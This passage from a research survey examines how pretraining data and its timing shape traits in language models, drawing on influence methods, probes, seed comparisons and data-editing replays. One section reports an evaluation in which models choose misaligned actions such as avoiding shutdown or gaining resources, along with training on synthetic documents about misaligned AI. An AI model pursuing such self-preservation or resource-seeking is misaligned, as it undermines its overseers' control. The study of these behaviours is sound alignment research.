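Matching the optimizer roughly doubled the correlation in these language models. The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the example and the end of training. On small image classifiers, the AdamW formula ranked examples almost perfectly when only a few steps remained. Pretraining usually uses high learning rates over a very long run, so the formula should estimate a batch's immediate effect much better than its effect on the finished model.

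Those two effects can differ a lot. TracIn adds up immediate effects as if they were permanent, but Banaei and colleagues found that the effect of a single exposure on a document's own likelihood fades. Both formulas in the table account for later training by multiplying the original change by a factor for each step that follows. If each step shrank the change by 0.1 percent, 37 percent would remain after 1,000 steps and almost nothing after 10,000.

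### When influence peaks or changes sign

Whether a text raises or lowers a trait can also depend on what the model has already learned. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this for the predictions of a toy model, a small two-layer network that learned which of 15 features each of eight objects has. The objects included a dog, a sparrow and a pine. The network first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally one mammal from another.

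Early in training, the dog example helped the network learn about the sparrow, because both are animals. Once the network started to separate mammals from birds, the same example made its predictions about the sparrow worse. The influence peaked around the time the network was learning a new distinction. Retraining the network without the dog showed much the same pattern. In another test, when Lee and colleagues removed examples only for short periods, the removal did the most damage at the predicted peak.

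They then studied Pythia models, using a measure of influence that doesn't require gradients of the trait. They sampled many slightly altered copies of the model around each checkpoint and checked whether the losses on two tokens rose and fell together. They averaged the results over classes of tokens, such as opening brackets, closing brackets and tokens that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The influence of pattern-continuing tokens on one another started to grow around step 128, peaked near step 30,000 and then declined. Very early in training, training on either kind of bracket helped the model predict the other, but this soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart.

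Nobody has shown the same for a trait, and a trait like sycophancy is very different from brackets, but it could plausibly happen. Early in training, both threatening and reassuring stories about AI might teach the model that AI is something people write stories about, which could make hostile answers more likely. Later, when the model can distinguish the two kinds of story, the reassuring ones might make hostile answers less likely.

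If a category's effect changes during training, a single average would mean little. Suppose that reassuring stories raise hostility by 3 points during the first third of training, do nothing in the second and lower it by 3 points in the last. Their average effect is zero, which is correct as a total but hides the changes in the first and last thirds. Nor could a researcher use it to predict the effect of adding more of these stories during midtraining. Matlin and colleagues argue that the value of a data change depends on the checkpoint, the rest of the data mix and how much training remains. A researcher should therefore calculate category scores at many checkpoints and report them as a curve.

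### When the probe moves and behavior doesn't

The persona vector changes during training, so if the researcher extracts a new one at every checkpoint, a curve based on projections can change even when the activations stay the same. For an activation of length 100, rotating the vector by half a degree can change the projection by up to 0.9, which could hide a real shift of 0.1. Keeping the vector fixed is better over a short replay, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors from neighboring checkpoints are similar.

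A fixed vector becomes less suitable over a long training run. In OLMo 3, the examples used to extract the evil vector also became more sadistic as pretraining went on, with most of the increase early, while the sycophancy examples became less and less indirect. Vectors with the same name from different points in pretraining can therefore measure somewhat different traits.

Training can also move activations along a trait direction for reasons unrelated to the trait. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 versions of one base model, each fine-tuned to show a different trait. A shift shared by all the versions made up about half the length of each one's average change in activations, and even versions with opposite behavior didn't move in opposite directions. Nghiem and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning could shift the projections substantially.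 In one comparison, two fine-tuned Llama models moved equally far along the main direction of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0 percent of the time and the other 29.2 percent. The full set of seven projections distinguished them. A batch-level study should track several unrelated traits and discount any change that appears in all of them.

Kaplan's experiment shows a different kind of mismatch. As the share of harmful medical advice in the fine-tuning data grew, the projection readings from inside Qwen3.5-9B changed steadily, but the model's answers barely changed until the share reached 90 percent. When Kaplan turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning, the answers shifted along with the readings, so the projection had detected a real change that reasoning kept out of the answers. This mismatch matters more for post-training than for pretraining, since base models don't normally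 reason before they answer.

A projection therefore has some use as a measure of behavior. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger projections onto an evil vector correlated with more evil answers in a fine-tuned model. But it compared responses from one model, which is easier than comparing models from different points in training.

A probe can also miss a change because of the prompts it uses. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes using a model's activations on preference data to predict which behaviors DPO would strengthen or weaken, and the predictions explained about 90 percent of the variation in what the model learned. General sycophancy tests showed almost no change after DPO, but the model had started to praise users who asked nonsensical, profound-sounding questions about physics. Even a precise probe would miss this if it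 averaged over ordinary prompts.

### Why document scores don't add up

The last step, estimating the effect of a whole category from the scores of individual documents, may be the least reliable. Adding up scores assumes that each document's effect is independent of the others. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* by retraining small models without groups of similar examples. The correlation between summed scores and the true effects ranged from strong to nearly zero, depending on the model and dataset, and TracIn did about as well as standard influence functions.

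Their correction adds a second-order term. If removing a group moves the parameters by δ, then

change in T ≈ ∇T · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the curvature of T. When the examples are similar, doubling the size of the group doubles the first term but quadruples the second. Including this term raised the correlation by as much as 0.67. It also helped when they chose fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 8B. Examples with the highest individual scores gave an average of 57 percent across seven tasks, worse than random examples (63 percent), while the corrected method reached 67 percent.

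Opposing effects within a category can also cancel out when summed. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, found that estimates tended to be less accurate for groups whose members had more varied scores. Reporting the spread of scores within a category as well as their sum would reveal such cases.

Redundancy is probably the biggest concern for a diffuse trait. Suppose n similar documents produce a trait score of 10 × (1 − e^(−n/1,000)), so that each new document adds less than the one before. After 3,000 documents the score is 9.5.

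| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Effect of the first document, times 3,000 | 30 points |
| Effect of the last document, times 3,000 | 1.5 points |
| Sum of each document's effect when the model saw it | 9.5 points |
| True effect of removing all 3,000 | 9.5 points |

Adding up the effects in training order gives the right total here, but it doesn't show which documents the trait depends on. The first 1,000 documents account for 6.3 of the 9.5 points in that sum, so even a perfect batch-by-batch record would date most of the trait to the first third of training. Without those documents, though, the other 2,000 would still have produced a score of 8.6.

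## Checking against runs with a different order or different content

To find out whether a trait depends on certain documents, a researcher needs a training run that leaves them out, edits them or moves them. Comparing existing runs takes the least compute, and developers have released several models trained on the same data in different orders. Replaying a single window of training with edited text takes a small fraction of the compute of a full run, while changing the content of a whole stage can take a full run or several.

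### The same data in a different order

If the text in one window made a trait rise, training on that text at a different time should change when the trait rises. Suppose a toxicity score jumps between steps 60,000 and 61,000, and a second run with a new shuffle spreads the million sequences from that window over all of training. If the second run's score also jumps near step 60,000, the text in the original window probably isn't the cause, and something both runs share, such as the learning rate schedule, is more likely. If the second run's score doesn't jump there, the text could still be the cause, but so could chance variation between runs.

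The runs for this comparison come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which adds nine runs to the original one at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run has its own seed, a number that determines the program's random choices, including the initial parameters and the order of the data. The software also shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so two runs train on the same documents but not the same sequences.

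*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured social bias at 40 checkpoints in each of the ten 410-million-parameter runs. Its two benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, count how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a version without the stereotype. Across the runs, bias rose quickly early in training and then changed little. The final scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. With only ten runs, the true standard deviation for CrowS-Pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.2 points. Two of the runs had spikes in their training loss, so runs without spikes may differ even less. Overall bias therefore seems to depend very little on the random order at this scale.

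Scores for narrower categories vary more. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance spanned 19.44 points across the ten runs, compared with 3.94 for the whole benchmark. That category probably has 72 items, since 19.44 percent is 14 out of 72. Ten models that answered 72 items by coin flip would span about 18 points on average, so much of the spread could be noise. Van der Wal and colleagues likewise suspect that the variation in their gender-bias scores comes mostly from unreliable benchmarks.

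Models with similar averages can still disagree about particular cases. Different PolyPythias runs agreed only moderately on two sets of science questions, with a kappa of about 0.5. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) reports that bias scores for individual professions correlated at only about 0.60 between runs of an older kind of model, which learns by filling in hidden words. A researcher timing a narrow attitude, such as hostility toward military AI, should therefore expect more variation between runs than the overall bias scores suggest. Averaging over seeds can help. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that human-like reasoning biases varied moderately across fine-tuning seeds, but their averages correlated strongly with the original models' scores.

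Order may matter so little partly because models learn stereotypes from common word associations, which any early sample of text contains. Yahia and colleagues found that bias in OLMo 2 1B rose most sharply in the first 6.8 percent of pretraining. The model tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly when its training text paired the relevant words more often, and this correlation was already significant by step 2,000.

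All ten PolyPythias orders are random, so similar paths across them show only that it hardly matters which random sample comes first. They can't show what would happen if a developer put all the toxic text at the end.

### Separating order from initialization

Each PolyPythias seed changes both the initial parameters and the data order, so a difference between two runs could come from either. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separates the two effects for a 300-million-parameter model by training five copies under each condition.

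| What differed between the five copies | Standard deviation of the final loss |
|---|---|
| Initialization only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |
| Both | 0.0082 |

If the two sources added up independently, changing both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. The measured value is lower, although five copies are too few to be sure of the difference. The paper's explanation is that any small disturbance is enough to produce most of the variation between runs. If so, a difference between runs with two different orders doesn't show that the timing of any particular text mattered, because the new order may have disturbed the run just as a different initialization would have.

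*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* also compares Pythia runs that differ only in initialization or only in data order. In both cases, the subject areas with the highest and lowest estimated contributions changed at similar points in training. But these are contributions to the model's training as a whole, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison for a specific trait.

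OLMo 2 1B offers a cleaner test of order. Its three official midtraining runs started from the same checkpoint, so initialization can't explain a difference between them. Yahia and colleagues tested only one run, and no published study appears to compare a trait across all three. The comparison would require no new training, but three runs give only a very rough estimate of how much scores vary between runs. If the three scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from 0.5 to 6.3 points.

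Even a rough estimate helps in judging changes in content. Yahia and colleagues also tested 25 models with a billion parameters, each trained on a different mix of data. In one series, the share of the DCLM-Baseline corpus rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 25, with Dolma making up the rest. The StereoSet scores were 61.0, 61.8, 61.4, 63.5 and 61.9 percent. They show no clear trend, and their standard deviation of about 0.95 points is only slightly larger than the 0.84 points between seeds of the smaller Pythia model. With one run per mix, these differences could easily be chance.

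### Replaying one window with edited text

A replay keeps the order of the training data and changes some of the text. *Rewriting History* divides the procedure into three steps. The researcher selects test items on which the model shows the behavior at some checkpoint, finds the documents in the preceding window that match those items, and then edits the documents and replays the window. The difference between the new checkpoint and the original estimates the effect of the edit.

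One of its case studies examines gender bias in OLMo 2 using WinoBias, a set of 783 sentence pairs. Each sentence contains two professions and a pronoun, and the model must say which profession the pronoun refers to. The researchers selected pairs that the model got right when the pronoun fit the stereotype and wrong when it didn't. In documents that mentioned those professions, they replaced the stereotypical pronouns with those of the other gender.

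| Model and steps | Stereotype | Sentence pairs | Documents edited | Tokens edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 5,500 to 6,000 | Male | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1B, 5,500 to 6,000 | Female | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7B, 2,000 to 2,150 | Male | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7B, 2,000 to 2,150 | Female | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The accuracy gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences shrank in all four cases, and it shrank more in the 1B model, which started out more biased. For that model, the replay covered only about a billion tokens. Changing less than 1 percent of the tokens in a short stretch of training therefore measurably reduced the bias, at least right afterward.

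The original checkpoint is a poor control because the researchers selected the pairs in a way that makes its gap on them 100 points by definition. Some of the errors were probably due to chance, so a rerun would show a smaller gap even without any edits. Runs that started from the same checkpoint and used identical data also gave different results, which the researchers attribute to how the software divides work among graphics processors. They therefore ran each version three times, including the one with the original text, and compared the averages.

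The experiments on factual knowledge show how hard it is to find all the relevant documents. For facts such as a country's capital, the researchers replaced every document in the window that mentioned both the subject and the answer. Accuracy on newly learned facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above the baseline of always giving the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer, which was 17 to 44 percent of the window.

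For exam-style questions, they used search methods to find matching documents. On a set of science questions, replacing the documents that a keyword search ranked highest lowered the 1B model's accuracy from 89.8 to 48.3 percent, still far above the 25.0 percent baseline. Many of the matches weren't very relevant. When GPT-5 checked the top matches, the share with enough information to answer the question ranged from 9.8 to 61.3 percent, depending on the questions and the matching method. The model may also have learned part of the answer from earlier windows.

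Matching is probably harder for a diffuse trait such as sycophancy, which has no keywords to search for. A small effect after editing could therefore mean either that the trait doesn't depend on this window or that the researcher edited the wrong documents. A clear effect is easier to interpret, because only the edited text differs systematically between the two sets of runs.

The Pythia paper had used the same idea on a larger scale in 2023. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7 percent of training, about 21 billion tokens, for models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with masculine pronouns in the data replaced by feminine ones. The retrained models chose the stereotyped pronoun less often on a version of WinoBias. The largest model went from favoring stereotypes to favoring their opposites, perhaps because the replacement left very few masculine pronouns. Scores on CrowS-Pairs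 also fell at every size, and predictions of ordinary text got only slightly worse.

For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also replaced the pronouns in the last 21 percent of training. These edits started earlier but also covered three times as much text, so comparing the two runs can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. A test of timing alone would edit the same amount of text earlier in training and then return to the original text.

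### Inserting content at chosen stages

A researcher can also add text that would otherwise be rare. Tice and colleagues added stories, articles and other documents about AI systems to the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, which took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

The test has 4,174 questions that put the model in the role of an AI assistant and offer it two actions, one of them misaligned. The misaligned action usually has an obvious advantage for the AI, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. For each of 2,671 questions, language models wrote thousands of documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and chooses one of the two actions. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so they show whether the effect generalizes. The table gives the share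 of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus about 1% documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus about 1% documents on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had a very large effect, including on the held-out questions. The documents about misaligned AI raised the rate by only six points on the matching questions and had no effect on the others. Filtering lowered both rates, but it's unclear which text was responsible, because much of what the broad blocklist flagged was unrelated to misbehavior.

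Tice and colleagues then varied the stage at which they inserted the documents.

| Stage | Synthetic tokens | Share of the text while inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion | About 1% |
| Midtraining only | 500 million | About 1% |
| An extra billion tokens after midtraining | 500 million | 50% |

Before post-training, inserting documents later changed the model's answers more, for both kinds of document. This pattern didn't hold after post-training. The model trained on documents about aligned AI throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for the model trained on them only at the very end. Late insertion was therefore nearly as effective, with about a tenth of the synthetic text.

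The results don't show that late text is inherently more powerful. The last version had a much higher concentration of synthetic text than the others and trained for an extra billion tokens, and the learning rate differed between stages. Most importantly, every version kept receiving the documents until the end of its base training, so the experiment can't show how much of an early effect would survive a long period of training without them.

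The first two rows are the most useful comparison for timing, because both models had the same midtraining mix but the first had also seen 5 billion synthetic tokens during pretraining. Those extra tokens didn't make the base model's answers change more, so the midtraining documents may have been enough by themselves.

Each version was also trained only once. The error bars cover differences between eight wordings of the prompt but not between seeds. Adding documents throughout training also changed the order of the other text. A drop from 45 to 9 percent is far too large to be seed variation of the size seen in Pythia's bias scores, but the difference between 13.2 and 15.2 percent could easily be chance. If misalignment rates varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, as the CrowS-Pairs scores did, detecting a two-point difference with 80 percent power would take about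 seven runs of each version, or about 280,000 GPU-hours in total at 20,000 per run.

Post-training also changed the effect of the documents about misaligned AI. The model trained on them throughout was more misaligned than the unfiltered model before post-training, but less misaligned afterward. When Tice and colleagues inserted such documents late in training, the increase in misalignment could survive post-training. They suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target, an idea that comes from experiments with toxic text.

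### Varying the share of toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained OLMo-1B models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five points, with two seeds per share. Each run used at most 192 GPU-hours, about a hundredth of what one of Tice's models needed, so it was practical to test six shares.

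Before any post-training, toxicity rose with the share of 4chan text up to 20 percent. Li and colleagues then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table shows Perspective's ratings, from 0 to 100, of the models' continuations of prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about 13 demographic groups.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
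| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before any treatment, 4chan text made the model more toxic, but after every treatment the model trained with it was less toxic than the clean model. The difference was large after DPO but too small after SFT to mean much with two seeds. The same reversal appeared on a second set of prompts. Toxicity after DPO was lowest with 15 percent 4chan text and higher again at 20 percent.

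Li and colleagues explain the reversal by how the model represents toxicity. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They measure the overlap for concept i as

entanglement of i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with another concept, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units along the direction for that concept. In a toy network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data had high entanglement, which fell as the researchers added more examples of it. A model that has seen plenty of toxic text may therefore represent toxicity more separately, which would make it easier to suppress without damaging anything else.

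The evidence from the language models fits this explanation reasonably well. Simple classifiers detected toxic text slightly more accurately from the activations of the model with 25 percent 4chan text than from those of the clean model. With weak steering, the model with 10 percent 4chan text was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its predictions of ordinary text were damaged less. The explanation applies less directly to DPO, which doesn't use a toxicity direction. The experiment also didn't test whether the better representation caused the larger drop.

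Because of this reversal, the measured effect of exposure timing can change sign depending on when a researcher measures it. Text that raises toxicity at every base checkpoint could still lower it in the finished assistant. A researcher should therefore put both the altered model and its control through the same post-training and report the trait before and after. Li's experiment varied only the amount of toxic text, so it's still unknown whether the reversal also depends on when the text appears in training.

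### Sharing one run among several experiments

Such comparisons would take less compute if several experiments shared one training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained OLMo 2 models with up to 2.7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens and ran ten experiments at once. Together, the experiments changed 1.8 percent of the tokens and had little effect on the models' overall performance. Five of them repeated earlier studies and reached the same conclusions, which suggests that sharing a run didn't distort the results.

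Testing four traits in separate experiments with a common control would take five runs, while testing them together in one experiment would take two. A researcher could use the three runs saved for more seeds, which none of Tice's comparisons had. Flattery and false agreement would be a poor combination because text targeting one could easily affect the other, but Bordt and Pawelczyk's interaction test can identify such problems before the full run starts.

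A shared design could also test timing. With four traits and four stages of equal length, a researcher could train four models on all four kinds of inserted text, one kind per stage, and rotate the order so that each kind falls in a different stage for each model. All the doses would be equal, and the models given a trait's text early would train without it afterward, which is the comparison missing from Tice's study. The stages would still have different learning rates, so the researcher would need to repeat the rotation with a constant learning rate to separate its effect from that of timing.
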